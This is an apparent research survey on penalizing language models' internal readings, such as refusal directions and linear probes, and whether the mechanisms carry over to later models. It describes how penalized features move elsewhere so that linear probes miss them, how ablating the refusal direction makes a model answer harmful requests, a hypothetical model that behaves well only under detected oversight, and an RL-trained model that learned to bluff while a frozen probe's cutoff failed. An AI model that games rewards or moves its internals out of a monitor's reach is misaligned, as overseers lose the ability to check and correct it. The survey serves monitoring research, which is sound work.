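# Training against internal checks and the loss of shared mechanisms across AI models

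## Internal checks, shared mechanisms and portable alignment targets

Developers judge a language model mostly by its outputs. They grade its answers and train it further where the answers are bad. Some researchers also want to use internal checks, which test the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or the parts of the network that compute them. For example, a researcher might look for signs that the model has classified a request as harmful, whatever the model then writes.

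A developer who has such a check can also train with it, by adding a penalty for bad readings, rewarding good ones, or keeping the models that pass and discarding the rest. All of these are training pressure. Suppose the developer does this to one model, and then to the next one, and the one after that. Will the later models still do the same thing in the same way? They may well do the same thing, since developers go on testing outputs. The doubt concerns "in the same way". If an aligned model means a model with certain internals, the definition helps with a successor only if the successor works alike inside. (A successor is a later model, either trained further from the same base model, which is the network as it stands after its first long training on text, or pretrained afresh.)

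Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a convenient example throughout because researchers have closely studied what happens inside a model when it refuses.

### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to their values. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "How do I pick a lock?", for example, it holds 4,096 activations at the question mark after layer 15. This running list is called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the token's starting values plus everything the layers so far have added. The additions come from attention heads, which move information between token positions,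 and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single position.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The standard example is the refusal direction, described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) run a chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, average each group's activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract to get **r** = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless). They do this for every layer and several positions, then keep the direction that best controls refusal. If **r̂** is that direction scaled to length one, the projection **r̂**ᵀ**x** is how far an activation **x** extends along it.

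A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to labelled activations, for instance to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its score is **w**·**x** + b, a weighted sum plus an offset. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that an activation can move any distance at right angles to **w** without changing the score. This matters a great deal when someone trains a model against a probe. A frozen probe keeps its old weights while the model changes, and a refit probe is fitted again on the changed model.

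Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them: **x** ≈ Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. One latent might be active on text about weapons and close to zero elsewhere.

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carry out one computation. In the induction circuit, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses that record to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a second "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. "Mechanism" is a looser term for any organisation of activations and components that produces a behaviour.

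Most tests use one of two interventions, ablation or steering. Ablation removes a direction or component from the computation. Ablating the refusal direction means applying **x**′ = **x** − **r̂r̂**ᵀ**x** at every layer and every token, and a chat model treated this way answers harmful requests that it would otherwise decline. Steering adds a direction, using **x**′ = **x** + **r**. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B with its refusal direction and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

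### Reading a property is not showing that it drives behaviour

A good probe score shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, and that even if it detects the property itself, later layers may never use that information.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compare what a probe reads with what the model uses by computing two numbers for each SAE latent. The product **w**·**d**ᵢ is the weight the probe places on latent i, and the gradient of the model's answer with respect to fᵢ measures how sensitive the answer is to that latent. The two numbers can rank the latents differently, and the probe's weights alone can't show whether they do. Finding out requires ablating the latents and checking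 whether the answer changes.

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) starts from the observation that models can represent sensitive content equally clearly but respond to it quite differently. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) had to use two directions for the same reason. The direction used by their harm detector detected harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, whereas the difference of means did.

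Interventions can also miss mechanisms. A model may keep a behaviour after ablation because it has a second way to produce it. Successful steering shows that a direction is one way to control refusal, but there may be others that nobody has looked for. Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient because removing it disables refusal and adding it induces refusal. This is strong evidence by the field's standards, but it doesn't settle whether refusal could depend on a different direction after further training.

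### Why define alignment over mechanisms at all

Internal checks are meant to catch outputs that look right for the wrong reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, gives the example of an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The system may make the same prediction, that the diamond will appear on camera, either because the diamond will stay put or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding the explanation for the prediction in cases known to be free of tampering, the "normal reason", and raising an alarm when the same prediction arises in some other way.

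Testing more outputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that behaves well whenever it detects a cue that it is under oversight, but not otherwise. If every test carries that cue, no finite number of tests can distinguish this model from an aligned one. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that training has a similar problem, because methods based on human feedback shape outputs without verifying the reasoning behind them.

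Some proposals go further than checking. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests that with good enough tools one could "just retarget the search", that is, find the process inside an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal and point it at a better one. *the pointer resolution problem* breaks this into three steps: identifying the AI's internal concept for the thing we want, identifying the search process, and connecting the two. It also warns that the concept may exist only in a fuzzy form.

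A more basic worry is that two mechanisms might differ without anyone being able to tell them apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* offers an analogy from number theory. Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a random a below n and checks that aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a on division by n. Primes always pass, but so do a few composite numbers, because of a coincidence among their factors. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, where subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. Fermat's test alone can't distinguish these numbers from primes. Better tests exist, and ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms defeat every efficient test. Still, it guessed there was only about a 20 per cent chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampered cameras.

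Leave that worry aside and suppose the mechanisms can be told apart. An alignment target over mechanisms then has four parts.

- A quantity, which is whatever inside the model ought to be high, low or present. For refusal it could be the projection onto the refusal direction at the end of a harmful prompt.
- A tool that reads the quantity: this particular vector at this particular layer, or a probe, an SAE latent, a procedure for finding a circuit.
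- A cutoff. "Refusal should be well represented" is not a target until someone says what reading counts as a pass, say a projection above some fixed value on 99 of 100 new harmful prompts.
- Evidence that the quantity drives the behaviour, from ablation and steering. Without it the target may govern a by-product.

The target is portable if a developer can apply it to a later model without working it out again. Each part of the target can fail to transfer separately. A cutoff depends on the scale of the activations, which varies from model to model, and Bosco and Srinivasan report that directly copying one model's layers and steering strength to another did not work. The causal evidence is the easiest part to forget. It applies only to the model on which the ablation was run, so a similar reading in a successor doesn't establish the same causal role there.

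### Four ways for two models to refuse alike

Whether a target carries over from one model to another depends on what the two models share, and "the same mechanism" has several meanings. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained models use the same features or circuits for the same behaviour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) criticises researchers for rarely specifying whether they mean shared features, shared circuits or a shared algorithm. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which two circuits might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and what region of the weights or activations they occupy. For a portable target, four levels of sameness matter most, and they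 run from the most demanding to the least.

Two models trained from one base start with the same weights, so their activation spaces share coordinates. If further training leaves the refusal direction roughly in place, a developer can reuse the original vector unchanged. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old vector still captures cos θ of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees. This reuse relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption. Where it holds, the quantity being measured and the tool for measuring it both carry over, and perhaps the cutoff does too.

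**The same features after a fitted linear map.** Two separately pretrained models don't share coordinates, and their activation vectors may differ in length, so the refusal vector of one is meaningless in the other. But the arrangement of features could still match, as two maps of a town match when one has north at the top and the other has east. *PRISM* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to run both models on the same inputs, record the activations A₁ and A₂, and fit a matrix W and an offset **b** such that A₂ ≈ WA₁ + **b**. Multiplying the first model's refusal vector by W then gives an estimate of the corresponding direction in the second.

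Bosco and Srinivasan point out that a flexible enough W can produce the second model's refusal direction from almost anything, because the data used to fit it already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They therefore also test a pure rotation, which can turn a space but can't stretch or reshape it. *PRISM* fits its map on benign inputs only, which at least keeps the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts out of the fit. When a match still holds under precautions like these, the quantity carries over to the second model, and the tool needs to be translated for that model.

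If a fresh probe works well in each model, that shows only that both contain readable information about harm. Frank does not claim that such models share a direction, geometry or code.

Two models could refuse by the same steps but use different components to carry them out. Frank proposes a mechanism of this kind, in which an attention head in the middle layers (the gate) responds to sensitive content and starts the process, and later heads (the amplifiers) strengthen the signal towards refusal. The proposed gate is in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 13 of Phi-4-mini. As Trott notes, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head numbers to match between models.

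Descriptions at this level can be too vague, since a loose enough one fits any two models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this by stating in advance which details may vary. A link in the circuit counts as replicated if the same intervention reliably shifts the result in the same direction and does so beyond a matched control, whatever the size of the effect. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) would go further and tie explanations only to quantities that don't depend on the implementation. If an alignment target rests on a shared algorithm, little more than the description carries over between models, so the developer has to find the gate again in every model, set a new cutoff and repeat the ablations.

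Two models might share only their input-output behaviour. For example, both might decline exactly the same thousand test prompts, one because it represents the harm a request would do and the other because it responds to alarming words. If a harmful request were worded blandly, the first model would decline it and the second would not. In this case, no part of an internal target carries over from one model to the other.

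Barez and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between strong universality, where the representations converge, and weak universality, where only the algorithms do. They find better support for the weak kind, though how much separately trained models share depends on how it is measured. The levels also don't nest perfectly, because two models can have matching features and still use them differently later in the computation.

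### Removal, relocation and scatter

Suppose a chat model refuses too much, and declines even to explain how to kill a Python process (that is, to stop a running program). Its developer sees that the refusal direction is strongly active on such prompts, and adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the activations' projection onto that direction. After training, the projection is low, which could have any of three explanations.

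In removal, the behaviour goes. The model explains how to stop the program.

In relocation, the model still refuses, but through a new mechanism, such as a second direction that the penalty didn't cover. Every model trained under the same penalty uses the same new mechanism.

In scatter, the models still refuse but use different mechanisms to do so, such as one direction in one training run, an unrelated direction in another, and a few late attention heads in a third. The outcome of a given penalty presumably depends on which other mechanisms for the behaviour are easy to learn in training.

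The frozen probe's reading falls in all three cases, so a developer who watches only that probe can't tell which has occurred. Testing outputs is enough to recognise removal, but distinguishing relocation from scatter requires comparing the internals of several models trained under the same pressure. The comparison also needs models trained without the penalty, because separate training runs produce somewhat different internals anyway, and only the additional difference can be attributed to the pressure. After relocation, a developer can find the new mechanism once and rewrite the target around it, but after scatter they have to search again in every model.

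A claim of scatter also has to specify the level of description. Suppose three models end up refusing along three unrelated directions, but in each of them a gate still triggers a chain of amplifiers. Their directions have scattered, but they still share an algorithm. A target written as a vector from one model would be useless for the other two, while one written as "a gate starts refusal and amplifiers strengthen it" would still apply to all three, though researchers would have to find the gate in each model.

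## How pressure on one mechanism can remove it, move it or scatter it

A developer who penalizes an internal reading during training is minimizing a sum of two terms. In slightly different notation from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the objective is

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ·C(θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, R is the task loss, C is the check's score (higher is worse), and λ sets how heavily the check counts. For the chat model that refuses too much, C could be the average squared projection onto the refusal direction.

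The task loss alone does not fully determine a network's mechanism, because networks that differ inside can reach the same R. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, examined 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

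Differences between circuit diagrams can exaggerate this variety. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. An automated search apparently returns one of several interchangeable diagrams each time, so a mismatch between two diagrams is not enough to show that a mechanism has scattered.

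### Why training might settle on one mechanism

Separately trained models will arrive at the same solution if it is much easier for training to find than the others. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, at least for a model's representations as a whole.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for a model that performs many tasks. Larger models can also get closer to the best representation, while small ones might stop at different approximations to it. Very large networks also have room for needlessly complicated solutions, but Huh and colleagues argue that simplicity bias steers them away from these. This bias is the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits to their data even when the training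 objective doesn't reward simplicity, and they expect it to grow with size.

The argument from many tasks is a version of what Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If every network that can do task A can also do task B, the networks that do A are a subset of those that do B. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a precise form of this principle for minimal networks, which are roughly those with no redundant units in any layer. If two such networks solve the same sufficiently hard task and their last layers match up to a linear map, then, with rare exceptions, their earlier layers must also match, down to individual units. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasizes task diversity instead, and argues that representations can converge as long as the tasks together span the structure underlying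 the data.

Some of this may not apply to refusal. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained to do well on many tasks, and the alignment they measured between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. Refusal is also a small part of what a chat model does. Once a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, turning that distinction into a refusal is probably easy, and under the contravariance principle, easy tasks have many solutions. So two models might represent the world in much the same way and still refuse through different mechanisms.

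### Spare routes inside one network

Redundancy within a network is another reason for doubt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. When they removed layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer and made up part of the loss. They had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backup. If networks have backup mechanisms, a penalty on one mechanism might make the network rely more on another.

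More recent work suggests that some of these apparent backups do not switch on in response to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal in an important component, which earlier studies had deleted, in four chat models judging whether statements were true. Of 81 directions downstream of the component, 68 had contributions that changed linearly with the signal. Of those 68, 52 were *counterweights*, which offset the component's signal even in the intact model. When the signal weakens, the counterweights oppose it less, which looks like repair although nothing has switched on.

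This is a reason to expect fewer spare mechanisms already present in a trained model. It is weaker evidence about what further training can build, because an ablation leaves the weights as they are, while a penalty acts over many training steps in which the rest of the network can change. Yamins and Nayebi's proof also doesn't apply to a network with any real redundancy.

### A toy model of agreement

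The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose several mechanisms would all produce the same refusals. Mechanism i has a cost cᵢ, which stands for how hard it is for training to find, and a training run ends with mechanism i with probability

pᵢ = exp(−cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ).

Two independent runs then agree with probability Σ pᵢ².

In Case A, one mechanism has weight 1 and twenty others each have weight exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The weights add up to 1 + 20 × 0.0067 ≈ 1.135, so a run finds the first mechanism with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88. Two runs agree with probability 0.78, nearly always because both found the first mechanism. If a penalty excludes that mechanism, the other twenty are equally likely, and two runs agree with probability 0.05.

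In Case B, the favourite mechanism has a cost of 0, the next has a cost of 3, and nineteen others have a cost of 8 each. If the favourite is excluded, most runs move to the second mechanism, because it has a far lower cost than the rest.

| | Costs | Agreement before | Agreement once the favourite is excluded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0, then twenty at 5 | 0.78 | 0.05 | scatter |
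| Case B | 0, 3, then nineteen at 8 | 0.90 | 0.79 | relocation |

The outcome depends on the gap between the mechanisms ranked just behind the favourite. In Case A these runners-up are tied, and in Case B the first leads the next by 5. Agreement between models under ordinary training doesn't reveal this gap, because high agreement shows only that the favourite is well ahead of the rest.

The toy model also shows a weakness in applying the convergence arguments here. The argument from many tasks implies that a penalty, as an added constraint, leaves fewer solutions. This is true in Case A, where the number of available mechanisms falls from 21 to 20. Agreement still collapses, because the penalty removes the mechanism that nearly every run had used.

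Experiments have found scattering in image classifiers trained to differ from an earlier network, and rerouting in language models after researchers blocked the features behind emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow bad task.

### When the favourite survives, and when the behaviour goes

A real penalty seldom excludes a mechanism outright. Fel and colleagues note that a finite λ need not enforce the intended constraint. If the check returns 1 for the favourite and 0 for every other mechanism, the penalty adds λ to the favourite's loss. In Case B the favourite has the lowest loss until λ reaches 3, and at λ = 1 87 per cent of runs still select it. At λ = 3 the top two mechanisms are tied and agreement drops to 0.44. Agreement then climbs back towards 0.79 as λ grows and the second mechanism takes over. Models that diverge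 under moderate pressure can therefore agree again under stronger pressure.

The number of rival mechanisms matters, as well as the gap between each rival and the favourite. In Case A, no single rival becomes as likely as the favourite until λ = 5, but by λ = 2 half of all runs already end up with one of the rivals, because there are twenty of them.

A network can also lower the value a check measures while keeping the mechanism. If training halves the signal along the refusal direction and doubles the weights that read it, the squared projection onto that direction falls to a quarter, but the later computation hardly changes. Ablating the old direction would still disable refusal in this model, so the part of the alignment target that has failed is its cutoff.

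Training is likely to remove a behaviour when the behaviour is worth less to the task than a replacement mechanism would cost. If Case A also includes the option of not refusing at all, at a cost of 2, about 11 per cent of runs would drop the behaviour before the penalty, and about half would once the penalty excludes the favourite mechanism. For the question about stopping a Python process, the desired answers presumably include no refusal, so dropping it would not hurt performance and nothing in training would rebuild it. For a request to help with a poisoning, the same training data reward refusal. One penalty could therefore remove the refusals that the developer dislikes and move the ones they want to keep to another mechanism.

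### Where a blocked feature can go

If training rebuilds the feature, its new direction could be very different from one run to the next. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a feature that can't use one direction still has 4,095 dimensions at right angles to it. If two runs each rebuild the feature in a random direction within those dimensions, the typical cosine between the two directions is 1/√4095, or about 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. A refusal vector taken from the first run would then capture about 1.6 per cent of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the second.

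Random choice is an extreme assumption, though, and Fel and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They analysed a small linear network in which an encoder turns inputs into activations, a fixed projection P deletes the direction that carried an unwanted feature, and an output head **w** reads what is left. If training continues, the encoder's weights for the unwanted feature change at the rate

−P**w** · E[δx],

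where x is the feature's value, δ is the output error, and E[δx] is the average of their product. The feature comes back along P**w**, a direction the head already reads. It comes back faster the more it would help to reduce the error, and if it wouldn't help at all, E[δx] is zero and nothing in the task loss rebuilds it.

They observed the same kind of movement in the vision model DINOv2, which they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures where the background always matched the type of bird. A penalty on one fixed background direction made the model insensitive along that direction, but the model encoded the background along another. Recomputing the penalized direction every 50 steps let the penalty track these changes, and with some forms of the penalty the model then stopped encoding the background at its final layer. In a separate test at a middle layer, they used a method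 that deletes whatever a linear probe can read. A linear probe then fell close to chance, but a nonlinear one still identified the background with an AUC above 0.98.

In a small simulated network, the form in which a deleted feature returned depended on how often the deleted direction was refitted. With 20 or more steps between refits, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, it returned in a nonlinear form, and the network kept using it almost as well as before. This was a single run, but it shows that two developers who penalize the same feature on different schedules could push it into different forms.

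This analysis suggests that models sharing a base will move the feature to roughly the same place rather than scatter it, because they start with the same later layers. Separately pretrained models have different later layers, so the feature's new coordinates will differ, but in each model it should end up close to the features those layers already use. However, the derivation covers a linear network with one output, while a language model's later layers read many directions. If 16 of those directions were equally suitable and each run picked a random mixture, the typical cosine between two runs would be 1/√16, or 0.25. That is far above 0.016, but still much too low to reuse a vector from one run in the other.

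### Moving everything, or moving one feature

A mechanism can change direction and still be universal. Suppose the second model is a copy of the first, with every activation multiplied by a rotation matrix Q and the later weights adjusted to match. Q rotates the refusal vector along with every other activation vector. Since (Q**a**)·(Q**b**) = **a**·**b**, all lengths and angles stay the same, and one fitted map recovers the original activations. Standard comparisons allow for this. Huh and colleagues compare inner products between pairs of inputs, which a rotation doesn't change, and Yamins and Nayebi count two residual streams as matching when a linear map plus an offset links them.

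Suppose instead that only the refusal direction moves, so that its angle to a direction for weapons changes from 60 degrees to 90. No rotation can line up both directions with their old positions, because the angle between them has changed. A developer who translates the old refusal vector through a map that works for weapons will therefore get the wrong vector.

To test for this, a researcher would fit the map on harmless text, as *PRISM* does, so that refusal can't influence the fit. They would then apply the map to the first model's refusal vector and compute the cosine between the result and the second model's own refusal direction.

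A low cosine alone is weak evidence that the pressure moved refusal, because harmless text may vary little along the refusal direction and leave the map poorly determined there. The researcher also needs to measure a control feature that was absent from the fit, and to repeat both measurements on pairs of models trained without the penalty. If the fitting text is all in English, the difference between French and English prompts can serve as the control. If the cosine falls for refusal but not for French, and only in the penalized models, the pressure has moved refusal relative to the model's other features.

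### Selection is pressure too

A developer can apply pressure without putting the check in the loss, by training several models and keeping one that passes. If one candidate in eight would pass, keeping only a passing model multiplies its probability by eight, or 2³, which is three bits of pressure. A choice among eight can apply at most three bits, and often applies less. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that taking the highest-scoring of n samples shifts the distribution by at most ln(n) − (n−1)/n. That result is about a model's answers, but the same reasoning applies to candidate models. For n = 8, the bound is 1.2 nats, or about 1.7 bits.

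Selection chooses among models that ordinary training already produces, whereas the gradient from a penalty can lead to a mechanism that ordinary training would almost never find. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates selection with invented numbers. Suppose 10 per cent of training recipes yield an aligned model, 90 per cent of aligned models pass a test, and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail it. A developer who tries recipes at random until a model passes has a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one, because 9 per cent of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9 per cent are misaligned and pass. By the measure above, this is about 2.5 bits of selection.

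Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails the check has a close neighbour in weight space that is misaligned but passes. Then a penalty for failing probably just moves the model to that neighbour, and the chance that it is aligned stays near 10 per cent.

A commenter objected that recipes are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, and that if nearly all of them fail, there are few successes to select from. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that it is better to train on some and hold others in reserve.

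Reinforcement learning allows something in between. Fel and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe's score can enter training. If the score is used only as a reward, it changes which answers the model tends to produce. If the gradient also passes through the score, training directly changes the activations behind any given answer. Using the score only as a reward is less direct, but the activations still shift as the weights change, so the mechanism may still move.

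Weak selection can still scatter mechanisms. In Case A, a developer who trains eight models has a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them avoids the favourite. If the check rejects only the favourite, the model they then keep uses one of the twenty alternatives at random. Two developers who succeed will therefore end up with the same mechanism only one time in twenty, the same rate as under the penalty. The pressure also accumulates if each generation starts from the model kept from the previous one, so ten rounds of keeping one model in eight can apply up to 30 bits of selection.

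## How far mechanisms carry over when nothing is trained against them

Researchers first need to know how much mechanisms differ between models that were not trained against an internal check, because only differences beyond that baseline can count as an effect of such training.

### A probe that still works after its direction has turned

Tsatsos fitted a probe on each of four base models from the Llama and Qwen families to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that base. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

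The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe and "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt absent from its training data.

Tsatsos also computed a safety direction for each model, the mean activation on unsafe prompts minus the mean on safe ones. This is essentially how Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction, but Tsatsos ran no test of whether the safety direction controls refusal. Between base and successor it turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUC of the unchanged probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.027. The distilled models had most of the larger turns:

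| Base model | Turn of the safety direction | Probe on its own base | Same probe, frozen, on the distilled model | Probe refit on the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

Simple geometry partly explains why the AUC changes so little when the direction turns so far. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with their centres d′ standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refit probe's AUC of 0.930 on the distilled Llama model corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A probe at 35 degrees to the best direction captures 82 per cent of that distance, or 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.886. A turn of 35 degrees should therefore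 lower the AUC by only about 0.04.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a refit probe could find, slightly more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the angles alone. Some of the turning was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from four models and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

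The classes were also easier to separate in the successors than in their bases. In the Llama row, the refit probe's AUC on the distilled model is 0.022 higher than the original probe's on the base, which offsets most of what the frozen probe loses through misalignment. A nearly constant AUC therefore doesn't show that the direction stayed the same.

### Why measure 38 other directions?

An angle of 30 degrees can only be judged against how far other directions turned, so Tsatsos built 38 control directions by the same method, using labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from the 35 ways to divide the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four. The other three divided the prompts by length, by whether the first word is "How" and by whether any later word has a capital letter.

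Distillation turned the safety direction slightly further than any of the 35 group splits did in three model families, and slightly less than any of them did in the fourth. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have turned many directions by similar amounts, with no special effect on the safety direction.

Similar angles could result from a single rotation that left the features' arrangement intact, or from each direction turning separately.

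The controls do supply a baseline. If a researcher penalized the safety direction while distilling one of these models and found that the direction had turned by 30 degrees, that would be no more than distillation causes by itself.

The baseline also depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that safety directions had turned by less than 3 degrees in models that other researchers had trained from the same four bases by reinforcement learning alone. A turn of 30 degrees would be remarkable in a penalized model trained by that method. A fair control therefore has to use the same training method, and about the same amount of training, as the penalized model.

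### What the transferred probe was reading

A probe for harm may respond mainly to words that often appear in harmful requests. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes, so the probes were clearly detecting more than vocabulary on these prompts.

The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.64, and the base models' probes scored 0.67 to 0.84. For Llama, the margin was only 0.03, which is within the uncertainty. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions such as a request for health tips.

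So the probes partly measure how dangerous a request sounds. This makes their transfer less reassuring, because the property that survived distillation may be partly the wrong one. A model could keep representing alarming language in the same way while its handling of actual harm changed. For an alignment target, a developer would need to show that the tool transfers and, separately, that it still measures the intended quantity.

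### Cutoffs can fail while the ranking survives

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If training added 3 to every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a cutoff at zero might flag every prompt.

In the distilled models, the frozen probes, with their original cutoff, flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, up from 29 to 42 per cent in the base models. Yet their AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. Cutoffs also failed to carry over between sets of prompts. When Tsatsos chose one that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

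In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model received a reward for a refutation only if a checker accepted it, but it also received one for claiming without proof that the conclusion was derivable. When the reward for the unproved claim was too high, the model learned to bluff. In the runs they count as collapsed, it gave the correct verdict on at most 20 per cent of the problems where the conclusion did not follow.

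A linear probe was fitted before this training to tell derivable problems from underivable ones, then frozen. In ten collapsed models it still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the scores of the underivable problems had risen, and with its original cutoff it misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of them as derivable. In the runs that ended honest, the probe with its original cutoff was still right on 91 to 99.6 per cent of problems.

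The collapsed models still distinguished the two kinds of problem, and a new cutoff set on some labelled problems would have recovered most of that distinction. A developer who relied on the old cutoff would have wrongly concluded that the distinction was gone. The reward never used the probe, so training on outputs alone was enough to break the cutoff.

A good ranking guarantees little about behaviour, though. The collapsed models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem, but that difference no longer determined their answers. If the quantity were an alignment target, the old tool could still read it, but the earlier evidence that it affected behaviour would no longer hold.

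Refitting the whole probe is a safer way to test whether the information is still present, but it can hide whether that information has moved. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result by Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, that the same reinforcement-learning algorithm preserved a refit probe's accuracy while changing its direction. To detect such a move, a researcher needs both a frozen probe, to test whether the old reading still works, and a refit probe, to test whether any linear probe can still find the information.

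### Stability depends on the position in the prompt

Rankings can also fail to carry over. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock fitted probes on each version and tested them on the other, rescaling each model's activations by their own average and spread so that the comparison tested the probe's direction and not its cutoff.

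At the tokens of the text itself, the probes lost little d′, at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many were already near perfect on the longer texts, so a small loss would not have shown there. On short chat messages, where a small loss could have shown, the largest was 0.16. Changing the kind of text lowered d′ more. When Laubrock fitted a probe on newspaper articles and applied it to chat messages in the same Gemma 3 model, the probe tended to rank the messages the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

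By contrast, at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the loss in d′ grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For scale, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

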